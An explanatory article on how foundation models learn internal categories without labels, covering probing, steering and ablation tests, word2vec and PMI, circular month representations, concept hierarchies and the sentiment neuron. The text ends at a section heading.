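# How Foundation Models Form Their Own Internal Categories, and How Those Categories Reach Downstream Tasks

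## What an internal category is and how researchers test for one

A foundation model is a model that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues introduced the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). They chose "foundation" because such a model is unfinished but serves as a common base for many other models. Their examples included BERT and GPT-3, which process text, and CLIP, which relates text to images. The models behind today's chatbots are also foundation models.

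An internal category is a grouping of inputs that a model represents similarly and uses in later computation. In a language model, for example, words for food may produce numbers similar to one another, and so may sentences in the past tense or messages from angry people. Developers choose the training task, and training produces both internal categories and the foundation model's behaviour, which Bommasani and colleagues describe as "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed".

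### From text to a prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, repeats this over a very large body of text. The right answer is the token that comes next in the text, so nobody has to write the answers by hand, which is why the method is called self-supervised (Vassar College lecture slides, 2025).

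The measure of error is the cross-entropy loss. For a text of $T$ tokens it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token. Suppose the text runs "the soup was too hot to eat". If the model gave "eat" a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the sum; at 0.05 it adds 3.0. A procedure called gradient descent then shifts each of the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that fix its computation, a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

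A grouping can lower the loss even though the formula has no term for food or mood. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a frustrated customer, who phrases a reply differently from a satisfied one. A model that represents the customer's mood will probably predict the reply better.

Nearly all large language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer's computation as a running sum. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, which is the start of the residual stream. The list then passes through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back, so the residual stream at any depth is the original list plus everything earlier layers have added. Attention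 layers move information from one token's list to another's. These alternate with layers of neurons, units that each output one number. A last step converts the final list into probabilities for the next token. All the numbers a model computes along the way are called activations.

The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, together with the weights that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so no single dimension is special. Researchers looking for a category such as food therefore search for directions rather than single dimensions. A direction is a fixed pattern across many values (for example, a lot of one, none of another and some of a third), and its strength can be measured for any input. A direction that represents one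 property of the input is called a feature. Directions may overlap slightly, which lets a model hold more features than it has dimensions. This is called superposition.

After pretraining a base model, developers adapt it. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, list the usual ways: putting instructions or examples in the prompt, fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples), and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. A downstream task is anything people use the model for. Adaptation starts from the pretrained weights, and therefore from whatever categories those weights produce. This is why Bommasani and colleagues warned that every adapted model inherits the defects of its base model.

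### Three tests on a model with three numbers

A grouping of inputs counts as an internal category if it passes three tests:

1. **Response.** The model's activations show a common pattern for members of the category and lack it for other inputs.
2. **Extension.** The same pattern appears for members that played no part in finding it.
3. **Effect.** Changing the pattern changes the model's output, in a way that the category would lead one to expect.

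The blog Astral Codex Ten explains how to look for a concept of "cat" in an imaginary AI with three neurons. Another made-up model of that size is enough to illustrate all three tests. The model is given "Ravi picked up the soup and", or the same words with another noun in place of "soup", and outputs either "ate" or "left". Just before the output, it has three activation values.

| Noun | Activations | Strength of food direction | Probability of "ate" |
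|---|---|---|---|
| soup | 1.0, 0.3, 0.6 | 1.16 | 89% |
| bread | 0.8, 0.7, 0.8 | 1.12 | 87% |
| hammer | 0.2, 0.6, 0.0 | 0.16 | 13% |
| ladder | 0.0, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.12 | 11% |
| mango | 0.7, 0.2, 0.9 | 1.10 | 86% |
| carpet | 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.14 | 12% |

To test for response, a researcher builds a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a category from activations. The researcher chooses the category in advance, in this case food, and builds the probe from only the first four nouns. The two foods average (0.9, 0.5, 0.7) and the two tools average (0.1, 0.5, 0.1). Subtracting the tool average from the food average gives the direction (0.8, 0, 0.6). To measure the direction's strength in an input, the researcher multiplies each activation by the matching number in the direction and adds the results. For soup, this gives 0.8 × 1.0 + 0 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1.16. A cutoff at 0.64, halfway between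 the two groups' average strengths, separates the foods from the tools perfectly. Four examples are easy to separate, so the researcher also tests the probe on mango and carpet, which were not used to build it. Both fall on the correct side of the cutoff, so the direction passes the extension test as well.

In the effect test, researchers change the model's activations while it runs. In this toy example, the final step computes the probability of "ate" from the strength $r$ of the food direction, as $1/(1+e^{-4(r-0.64)})$. Steering adds to a direction or subtracts from it. Adding one unit of the food direction to the activations for ladder changes them to (0.8, 0.4, 0.8) and raises the probability of "ate" from 11% to 87%. Ablation switches a direction off, for example by setting its strength to zero. Doing this to the food direction for soup lowers the probability of "ate" from 89% to 7%.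 The probability falls only to 50% if the researcher instead sets the strength to its average of 0.64, which better represents a model with no information about food. Ablation shows that the model was relying on the direction for this sentence, whereas steering shows only that the direction can change the output.

A twin of this model could have the same activations for every noun but a final step that uses only the middle value. The probe would give identical results on the twin, and mango would still be classified as a food. But the food direction has a zero in the middle position, so adding or removing it changes neither the middle value nor the twin's output. The twin's activations therefore contain information about food that the twin does not use for this choice.

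### Real models that behave like the twin

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that probes can find information a network doesn't need for its task. They trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered the tense of new sentences from these networks with 78 to 83% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. This was about as accurate as probes on networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started from. In a related comparison, starting the simplest network from random vectors cut the probe's accuracy on tense from 84% to 60%.

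A probe's accuracy can also come from the probe itself rather than the model. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes a control that Hewitt and Liang devised in 2019. Researchers give the words random labels, train the same probe on those, and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. A flexible probe may do well on both, which means it has memorised the words and its accuracy is weak evidence about the model. Belinkov's larger complaint is that researchers train the probe separately, after the model has been trained, so even a well-controlled result is only a correlation.

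In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used ablation to study six grammatical properties in BERT. For each property, they trained a probe, removed the directions it had found, trained another on what was left, and continued until no simple probe could beat always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words. A probe could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, but removing that information barely changed word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Removing coarse part of speech (noun, verb and so on) cut it from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 89.7%. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had essentially no relation to how much word prediction worsened.

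BERT could see the word it was predicting in those runs, which explains the very high scores. With the word hidden, removing part of speech still lowered the score from 57.0% to 33.3%, while random removal lowered it only to 54.6%. The result for phrase beginnings is weaker than it looks, because the researchers intervened near the end of the network, and they suggest that an earlier layer may already have used the information. A failed effect test is therefore evidence against a category only at the layer tested, and other layers have to be tested separately.

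Researchers also need to be careful about which effect they expect, because a feature that responds to a word may not make the model produce it. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) studied features in Google's Gemma 2 models. They found these features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break activations into parts. They scored each feature on whether it responds to certain words and on whether strengthening it makes the model produce those same words. Few features scored high on both. Features that responded to words were common in early layers, while features that made the model produce words were common in late ones. For example, one early-layer feature responded to "primary" but scored almost zero on producing it. A late-layer feature made the model write about hair, although the words that activated it most were not words for hair.

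When the researchers pushed the "primary" feature very hard, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". The feature rightly gets a lower score for this, because such repetition is a poor way to steer a text towards a topic. But the repetition is also what one would expect of a category that stands for "the last word was *primary*", and it suggests that later layers do use the feature.

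Philosophers have worked on the same problem under the name "representation". According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), Harding proposed in 2023 that activations represent a property only if they carry information about it and the system uses that information for its task. She also required that misrepresentation be possible. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) turns this last condition into an experiment. If researchers insert the information into an input that lacks it, the model should become more likely to mistake the input for one that has the property. The ladder that Ravi ate is an example of this. *Representation in large language models* objects that tying representation to one task makes the conclusions less general, and it would drop the misrepresentation condition. The condition that the system must use the information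 also has support outside AI. *Use and usability* (2026), a review that covers neuroscience, argues that a pattern in one brain area may not count as a representation if no other part of the system can access it.

### A category that passes

Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic ran all three kinds of test on the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character feels that emotion. They then computed a direction for each word by averaging the activations over that word's stories and subtracting the average over all emotions. They also removed patterns prominent in emotionally neutral text.

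The directions responded to matching passages in large collections of documents that the researchers had not used to make them. They also responded to messages that never name the feeling, such as one about an eviction notice after 18 months without work. When the researchers changed only the number of milligrams in a sentence about taking a painkiller, the readings differed between safe and dangerous doses, which is hard to explain if the directions only detect emotional words.

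For the effect test, the researchers asked the model to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, then turned its choices into Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. "Being trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, "formatting data into tables" scored 1374, and "helping to defraud elderly people" scored 583. They then steered the model with emotion directions on the words describing half of the activities. The "blissful" direction raised the ratings of those activities by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" direction lowered them by an average of 303. Across 35 emotions, the directions associated with high ratings before steering also tended to raise ratings when added (a correlation of 0.85). The researchers claim that these categories shape the model's output, and take no position here on whether it feels anything.

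### What "no human drew it" means

People wrote the text that a language model learns from, and many of the words in it already name categories, such as "food", "angry" and "verb". Engineers selected the text and chose the training task. But during pretraining, nobody labeled examples as food or anger or told the model which groupings to form. Researchers used the 171 emotion words to search a finished model, and the list had no role in its pretraining.

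In a classifier with a fixed list of labels, by contrast, people choose the categories. A company that wants to sort its mail into complaints, questions and praise pays people to apply those three labels to thousands of letters, then trains a model to reproduce their decisions. The model has to give a letter of any other kind one of the same three labels. Bommasani and colleagues note that the cost of labelling limits this kind of training, and that predicting parts of the text itself may yield richer models than a short list of labels does. A deep network trained on three labels also forms intermediate features that nobody specified, but its training rewards only those that help tell the three apart, while next-token prediction rewards any grouping that helps predict text on any subject.

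A category in a finished chatbot may come partly from later training, when developers fine-tune the model to play a helpful assistant, often on examples that people wrote or rated. The first question about any category is therefore where it came from, and whether it was already in the base model. The second is what it does in later uses, including uses its developers never had in mind. The third is how researchers found it, since a probe can only find a category that somebody has thought to name.

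## How word classes and months arise from which words occur together

Researchers can explain the origin of word groups more completely than that of most other internal categories, because much of the explanation needs only counts of which words occur near each other. Before neural language models existed, Harris (1954) asked in *Distributional Structure* how far linguists can describe a language by distribution, or where each element occurs relative to the others. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Distributional Semantics*, he made explicit the distributional hypothesis, the claim that words with similar meanings have similar distributions.

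A program that learns from text has to use the hypothesis in reverse, inferring similar meaning from similar surroundings. This works well for "cat" and "dog", which both follow "feed the" and precede "slept", but less well for "hot" and "cold". People use "hot" and "cold" in almost the same sentences, so a program with only text will readily group them together and have more trouble learning that they are opposites.

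### A network that sorted 29 words

Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, built a small network to see whether word classes would form from word order alone. A program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate" and "cat move", by filling 15 templates from a list of 29 nouns and verbs. One template was a human noun, a verb of eating and a food noun. Elman joined the sentences into one stream of roughly 27,000 words, with no markers between sentences.

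Each word entered the network as 31 numbers, one of them a 1 and the rest 0. The program chose the position of the 1 at random, so the input contained no information that "cat" has more in common with "dog" than with "smash". These numbers went to 150 hidden units, which also received their own values from the previous word, and the network then predicted the next word. It went through the stream six times in training. Today's language models do the same task in pretraining, on a much larger scale and with a different architecture.

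The network could rarely predict the exact word, since any of several verbs might follow "woman". Elman therefore compared its output with how often each word followed the same opening words in the corpus. The average similarity was 0.916, where 1 means identical proportions.

To find out how the network did this, he froze its weights and averaged the hidden units' values over all occurrences of each word. A clustering program then arranged the words in a tree by how similar their averages were. Nouns and verbs formed the two main branches. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate, the animate nouns into humans and animals, and the animals into large and small ones. Foods and breakable things formed groups among the inanimate nouns, and verbs that always take an object separated from verbs that never do.

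Averaging might produce such a tree even in a network that has learned nothing. The hidden values depend partly on the preceding words, and words of one class follow similar words, so their averages may be similar. Elman, who credits this objection to Tony Plate, responded by also clustering every individual occurrence. No occurrence of any word landed in another word's branch, so the words did not overlap in a way that averaging had obscured. This doesn't establish how much of the tree would appear without training. Testing that would require clustering the hidden values of an untrained copy of the network in the same way.

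In a second experiment, which resembles the extension test, Elman replaced "man" everywhere with "zog", a word whose input pattern was new to the network, and ran 10,000 new sentences through without further training. "Zog" took the place in the tree that "man" had held, so its position must have come from the words around it. Neither experiment included a test for effect.

Elman's network received no labels, but his templates already contained the word classes, because he had decided which nouns go with "eat". The resulting language was unusually tidy. *Structured Semantic Knowledge Can Emerge Automatically from Predicting Word Sequences* reports a similar experiment on over 5 million words of real speech to children. All three kinds of network in the experiment, including Elman's design, learned complex semantic relationships among 720 test words.

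### What word2vec computes

A clustering tree shows which categories formed but doesn't explain why those formed instead of others. To explain this, researchers turned to word embedding models, which are simple enough to solve with algebra. These models give each word a single list of numbers, called its vector, that stays the same in every sentence. The best known is word2vec, which Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013.

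The explanation starts from a measure called pointwise mutual information, or PMI. For a word $w$ and a nearby word $c$ it is

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)=\ln\frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)\,P(c)}.$$

The top of the fraction is how often the two words occur near each other, and the bottom is how often they would by chance, given how common each one is. If "cat" and "purr" occur together 20 times as often as chance predicts, their PMI is $\ln 20$, or about 3.0. Unrelated words have a PMI of zero, and words that occur together less often than chance predicts have a negative PMI.

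Training word2vec means teaching it to tell real pairs of neighbours from random pairs. For each real pair, the program draws $k$ random ones. It multiplies the two words' vectors, number by number, and adds up the results to get a score $x$. (Each word has a second vector for its role as a neighbour.) The model's probability that the pair is real is $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. Suppose a certain pair occurs $a$ times in the text and would occur $b$ times by chance. The random draws then produce it about $kb$ times, and training tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

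$$a\ln\sigma(x)+kb\ln\sigma(-x).$$

Its slope is $a\,\sigma(-x)-kb\,\sigma(x)$, which is zero when $\sigma(x)/\sigma(-x)=a/(kb)$. The left side equals $e^x$, so the best score is $x=\ln(a/b)-\ln k$. Since $a/b$ is the ratio in the definition of PMI, the best score for any pair is its PMI minus the constant $\ln k$.

Levy and Goldberg published this derivation in 2014 in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*. The matrix in the title is a table with a row for every word, a column for every neighbour and their PMI in each cell. Factorising it means writing it as the product of smaller matrices, which here are the two sets of vectors. Nobody programmed word2vec to compute PMI, which linguists had long used to measure word association, but it learns to do so through training.

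The result is exact only if the vectors are long enough to fit every cell. Levy and Goldberg used vectors of 100 to 1,000 numbers for a vocabulary of 189,533 words. With vectors this short, the scores must be inexact in many cells, and the categories come from the pattern of these errors. A model that could store every pair separately would not have to treat "cat" and "dog" alike.

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, worked out which approximation the model learns. They replaced word2vec's loss with a simpler formula that is close to it when the scores are small, used one vector per word instead of two, and weighted the pairs so that errors on all of them count equally. Training then minimises the sum of squared differences between the scores and a new table:

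$$M^{\star}_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}.$$

Each cell holds the frequency with which two words actually occur together minus the frequency expected by chance, divided by the average of the two frequencies. When the two frequencies are close, this nearly equals PMI, but it always stays between −2 and 2. The cell for "cat" and "purr" is 1.81. Two words that never occur together get −2, where their PMI would be minus infinity.

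The best short vectors for such a table come from its eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, that is only rescaled when multiplied by the table. The scaling factor is its eigenvalue, and the two together are an eigenmode. The best vectors of length $d$ use the $d$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. A word's vector consists of its entries in these $d$ scaled eigenvectors.

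Karkada and colleagues checked that the simplifications had not removed what they wanted to explain. They trained both models on 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and a vector of 200 numbers for each word, then used the vectors to complete analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to what?" Word2vec got 68.0% right and the simplified model got 65.1%. Factorising the new table directly, without training, gave 66.3%. Factorising raw PMI the same way gave 8.4%, because word pairs that rarely occur together have huge negative values, and the factorisation mostly fits those.

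### Cat, dog, car and van

A table with four words is small enough to solve by hand. Let each word have an association of 1 with itself, 0.6 with the other member of its pair (cat with dog, car with van) and 0.2 with the members of the other pair. This table has four eigenvectors:

| Pattern | cat | dog | car | van | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All words | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Animals against vehicles | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1.2 |
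| Cat against dog | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Car against van | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.4 |

We can check the second line by multiplying the row for cat by the pattern, which gives 1 + 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.2. The row for car gives −1.2, so multiplying the table by the pattern gives 1.2 times the pattern.

Suppose the model has room for only two numbers per word, so it keeps only the first two patterns. After scaling each pattern to length 1 and multiplying by the square root of its eigenvalue, cat and dog are at (0.71, 0.55), while car and van are at (0.71, −0.55). The score for cat with dog is now 0.8, which is too high, and the score for cat with itself is 0.8 instead of 1. The scores between animals and vehicles are exactly right at 0.2. No other choice of two numbers per word has a smaller total squared error.

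The second number is therefore positive for animals and negative for vehicles, although the table contains no entry for "animal". A person looking at the vectors can label the direction "animal". If each vector has four numbers, the model can also distinguish cat from dog, and the second number still separates animals from vehicles.

Real tables give less tidy patterns. In Karkada and colleagues' Wikipedia vectors, the words closest to the first direction are people's names, such as "jones" and "scott". Those closest to the second concern government, and those closest to the third concern geography. Words like "combat", "enemy" and "naval" are closest to a later direction. The words closest to the hundredth direction include "northern", "worker", "laid" and "contributions", which share no obvious theme.

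These leading directions are topics, whereas Elman's tree sorted words by grammar as well as meaning, probably because the two models learned from different word statistics. Elman's network had to predict the next word, so it grouped words that can fill the same slot. Word2vec learns from neighbours within several words on both sides and mostly ignores their order, so it groups words from the same kind of article.

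Word2vec still represents grammatical distinctions, but often as mixtures of directions. Karkada and colleagues subtracted one vector from the other in pairs like "went" and "going" and found that the average difference came mainly from a few strong directions, many of them related to history or change over time. Including weaker directions helped at first but later added mostly noise. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Karkada and colleagues, 2025) likewise starts from the observation that analogies such as king and queen already appear in the top eigenvectors of a co-occurrence table.

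### Why broad distinctions come first

The eigenvalues also determine the order of learning. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2019), explained this with a network that receives an item, such as a canary, and must output a list of its properties. The network multiplies the input by one set of weights and the result by another, with nothing nonlinear in between. It can represent only what a single layer could, but it learns differently. A change to one layer has little effect while the other is still weak, so the network learns each distinction slowly at first, then faster as both layers strengthen, until the learning levels off.

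The larger a distinction's singular value, the sooner the network finishes learning it. Singular values play the role of eigenvalues in a table whose rows and columns stand for different things. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* points out that in a network without a hidden layer, learning speed does not depend on these values.

Saxe and colleagues used the theory to account for how children learn about the world, where broad distinctions such as plant and animal come before finer ones. People supplied the list of properties in that model, however. Karkada and colleagues derived the same kind of learning for text alone. If a pattern with eigenvalue $\lambda$ starts at a small strength $s$, it reaches about half its final strength at time

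$$\tau=\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\lambda}{s}.$$

With $s=0.001$, the pattern shared by all four words in the example reaches that point at time 3.8 (in arbitrary units), animals against vehicles at 5.9, and cat against dog at 15.0. At time 8, the distinction between animals and vehicles has 92% of its final strength, and the one between cat and dog has 6%. Even a model with room for all four patterns therefore passes through a stage where its vectors for cat and dog are nearly the same. Anyone who used the vectors at that stage to decide which animals bark would probably include cats.

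Broad distinctions tend to have large eigenvalues because they involve more words. With ten animals and ten vehicles and the same associations as before, the eigenvalue for animals against vehicles rises from 1.2 to 4.4, while the eigenvalue for any distinction within a group stays at 0.4. Karkada and colleagues proved their result only for word vectors that are already aligned with the final patterns when training starts. For small random starting values, they gave a derivation but not a full proof. In experiments, word2vec with its usual starting values matched the prediction well. Researchers test whether large models follow the same order by studying copies saved during training.

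### Why months lie on a circle

Animals and vehicles are separate groups, but months run into one another. Suppose the association between two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year, so that January and March are as closely associated as November and January. Write $C(d)$ for the association at a distance of $d$ months. Now give month number $m$ the value $\cos(30^\circ m)$, which rises and falls once a year, and multiply this pattern by the table of associations. The months $d$ places before and after month $m$ together contribute

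$$C(d)\left[\cos 30^\circ(m-d)+\cos 30^\circ(m+d)\right]=2\,C(d)\cos(30^\circ d)\,\cos(30^\circ m).$$

The contribution from each distance is a multiple of $\cos(30^\circ m)$, so the sum of the contributions is too. The wave is therefore an eigenvector. The same argument works for the sine and for waves that rise and fall two or more times a year.

If the association between two months starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.6 for each month of distance, the largest eigenvalue is 3.81. Its pattern gives every month the same number, so it doesn't help to tell them apart. The cosine and sine that repeat once a year come next, both at 2.09, followed by the two waves that repeat twice a year, both at 0.80. The other eigenvalues are smaller. Slow waves have large eigenvalues because nearby months have similar values, which reinforce one another, while in a fast wave they partly cancel out.

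A model that keeps the constant pattern and the next two gives each month the coordinates $\cos(30^\circ m)$ and $\sin(30^\circ m)$, multiplied by 0.59. These points lie on a circle in calendar order, with December next to January. Describing a month's position in this plane takes two directions, while food in the earlier toy model needed only one.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found such circles in real language models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into entries from a large dictionary, and grouped entries that pointed in similar directions. In OpenAI's GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century each lay on a circle in the right order. The days and months also did so in Mistral 7B, a larger open model.

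Plotting any two properties against each other gives a plane, so Engels and colleagues needed a criterion for when two dimensions belong together. They count a two-dimensional feature as reducible if some rotation splits it into two parts that vary independently or never occur at the same time. Latitude and longitude might be an example of parts that vary independently. On a circle, the two coordinates constrain each other, so when one is at its maximum, the other must be zero. The weekday plane scored as less reducible than typical planes from other groups of dictionary entries.

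The models also use the circles. Engels and colleagues studied sums such as counting forward a number of days from a given weekday, where the count starts over at the end of the week. When they moved the activations along the circle, the answers of Mistral 7B and Meta's Llama 3 8B changed predictably. Elman's experiment did not test whether the structure it found affected the model's output. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, found that weekdays form a circle in both a Llama model's activations and its output behaviour, and found similar structure for months, letters and ages.

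### Where the circle comes from

The circle makes calendar arithmetic easy, but there is good reason to think it can form without training on such arithmetic. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found the same circle in word vectors that were not trained to do arithmetic and were made only from counts of word pairs in Wikipedia.

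The derivation assumes that how often two months occur together, relative to chance, depends only on the time between them. This is approximately true of Wikipedia, where the frequency falls roughly exponentially with that time. The predicted shapes matched both the word vectors and the activations of Google's Gemma 2 2B, recorded at the last token of prompts such as "The month of the year is January". The theory predicts the relative sizes of the waves better than their absolute sizes. Its simplest version assumes that no eigenvalue is negative, but about half of them are in real text.

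The same argument applies to other ordered sets of words. Years do not wrap around, so their vectors lie on an open curve instead of a circle. Faster, weaker waves appear as ripples in this curve. It also has kinks at the years of the two world wars, because Wikipedia contains so many articles about them. US states spread out in two dimensions, and their strongest patterns vary slowly across the map.

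These waves also explain Gurnee and Tegmark's 2024 finding that simple probes can read dates and places from activations, because a sum of enough waves can approximate a straight line. Karkada and colleagues trained a probe on 60 years between 1900 and 2020 and tested it on 60 others. The probe located years more precisely as they gave it more waves, until it began to memorise its training examples. A successful probe for "year" therefore doesn't mean that the model has a single year direction, since the line may exist only in the sum of waves that the probe has learned.

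Karkada and colleagues took the table of associations among Wikipedia's 25,000 most common words and set every association between two months to zero, the value for words that occur together only by chance. They then used the altered table to compute a vector of 1,000 numbers for each word. The months still formed a circle in calendar order, and the scores between months even came close to the erased associations.

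The missing information came from how often each month occurs with seasonal words. "Ski" occurs more with December than with August, and "beach" occurs more with August. Two months that never occur together can still have similar relations to thousands of seasonal words, and the strongest patterns in the table reflect all of these relations. In a smaller table, the 12 months and just ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months. The number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not enough, because they aren't tied to seasons.

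The twenty-word version of the animal example shows why this works. The more words share a distinction, the larger its eigenvalue. Karkada and colleagues proved that the seasonal eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words. The associations among the months fill 144 cells however large the vocabulary is, so erasing them hardly disturbs the strongest patterns. Although the experiment changed entries in a table and did not retrain a large language model on edited text, it suggests that deleting the sentences that state a category most directly would often fail to keep it out of a model.

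### Trees of concepts

In May 2026, Nava and Wyart's *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* extended the argument to "is-a" relations, such as "an owl is a bird" and "a bird is an animal". Nava and Wyart took these relations from WordNet, a hand-made database of English in which general concepts branch into more specific ones. Words that are close together in WordNet occur together more often than words that are far apart. In the curve they fitted to the data, the average association between two words falls to roughly 29% of its previous value with each additional step between them in the tree.

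From this they derived what the eigenvectors of a regular tree look like. For example, a tree might have organism at the top, plant and animal below it, and flower, tree, bird and fish at the bottom. Swapping the matching nodes on the two sides of a branch leaves every distance unchanged, so an eigenvector can have either equal or opposite values at those nodes. The first eigenvector has the same sign for all seven words. The second is positive for animals and negative for plants, or the reverse. The third and fourth, which have equal eigenvalues, separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Nava and Wyart proved that if the association is always positive and falls with distance, the main eigenvector for a higher branch has an eigenvalue at least as large as that for a lower branch. Broad distinctions therefore appear before finer ones, as in Saxe and colleagues' network, although here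 nobody gives the model a list of properties.

The researchers tested the prediction on many small trees from WordNet, each with three levels of branching. The strongest patterns in word2vec vectors overlapped with the predicted ones far more than they did when the researchers shuffled the words. The same was true of Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors, which the model uses in its last step to score each possible next token.

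Park and colleagues had proposed a different reason for this geometry: a model should be able to change a representation from bird to fish without changing how strongly it represents an animal. The direction that distinguishes birds from other animals should then be at right angles to the direction that all animals share. Nava and Wyart found approximately right angles in Gemma, but they also found them in vectors computed from the fitted curve alone, without any model or task. Right angles are therefore poor evidence that a language model has a special mechanism for hierarchies, though a model may still use them.

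This test is easier than it may seem because it uses unembedding vectors. Each token has one such vector regardless of the sentence, so these vectors are among the parts of a language model most similar to word2vec. The researchers also left out ambiguous words, because WordNet gives them several places in the tree. A harder test would use activations from the middle of a sentence, where the same word can mean different things.

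### From word pairs to whole contexts

A transformer learns to predict the next token from everything before it, rather than from a table of word pairs, and the proofs about word vectors do not cover this kind of learning. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) partly closes this gap. It studies a simplified model of next-token prediction and again finds that concepts emerge as the principal components, the strongest patterns of variation, in the statistics of the training data. Some evidence also suggests that language models learn simple correlations between tokens before more complex ones. If so, the categories that come from word pairs would form early, and later training would build on them.

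The word "May" can be a month or a verb, as in "it may rain". Word2vec gives both uses the same vector, whatever the context, so the vector lies away from the circle of months. Karkada and colleagues left it out when they computed the circle for their word vectors. In Gemma 2 2B, this problem disappears if the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, and the arrangement of the months then becomes more circular from layer to layer. The pair counts may explain why the months form a circle, but they do not explain how the layers distinguish the month from the verb.

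Counts of word pairs also leave out order. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same pairs, but continuing the story correctly depends on who was bitten. The emotion directions that Sofroniew and colleagues found in Claude Sonnet 4.5 raise a similar difficulty, because their readings differed between safe and dangerous doses of a painkiller. Whether a dose is dangerous depends on the drug, and it is hard to see how a table of associations between two words could capture that.

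Some of the structure in a language model comes from how text is split into tokens, rather than from meaning or which words occur together. Gemma 2 2B reads numbers digit by digit, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 produce similar activations because they end in the same digits. One of its strongest patterns for US states separates two-token names, such as New York, from the rest, so anyone who looked only at the strongest patterns and expected them to reflect geography would misread it.

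The theory of word pairs is thus most convincing for categories that belong to individual words, such as topics, months and kinds of animal. It predicts the shape of these categories, and the same shape appears in models with very different designs. It explains much less about categories that belong to a whole passage, such as whether a review is favourable. For example, a review that calls a film neither "brilliant" nor "moving" is negative, even though it contains both words of praise.

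## Why a sentiment category learned for prediction serves later tasks

A network can learn to tell a favourable review from an unfavourable one without any labels. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network only to predict the next character in Amazon product reviews. One of its units tracked whether the text expressed approval or disapproval.

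### One unit out of 4,096

The network was an LSTM, a common design before transformers. It reads text one byte at a time (one character in plain English) and after each byte updates 4,096 units, whose values summarise the text so far. Researchers at OpenAI trained it on 82 million reviews from 1996 to 2014. A single pass through these 38 billion bytes took about a month on four graphics processors.

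They then ran labelled sentences from film reviews through the trained network, recorded the units' values at the end of each sentence, and trained a linear classifier on those values to separate praise from criticism. The classifier got 91.8% right on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard test, compared with 90.2% for the previous best system, a combination of 30 models. With only a dozen labelled sentences, it matched some strong earlier systems, and with a few hundred of the 6,920 in the full training set, it beat all of them.

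The classifier's weights showed that this was because nearly all the useful information was in one unit. On full-length film reviews from the website IMDB, this unit's final values formed two clusters, one favourable and one unfavourable. A cutoff on this value alone classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, and using all 4,096 units raised that only to 92.88%. A classifier that starts from such a unit mainly has to learn which unit to use and which end of its range means approval.

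The unit also affected what the network wrote. Radford and colleagues held it at a fixed value while the LSTM generated text one character at a time. At +1 the network produced praise ("Best hammock ever!"), and at −1 it produced complaints about broken products and wasted money. Some of the negative reviews still contained a cheerful sentence, perhaps because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. The paper shows samples but doesn't report how often their sentiment matched the unit's value, so we can't tell how reliable the effect was.

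### Why tracking sentiment lowers the loss

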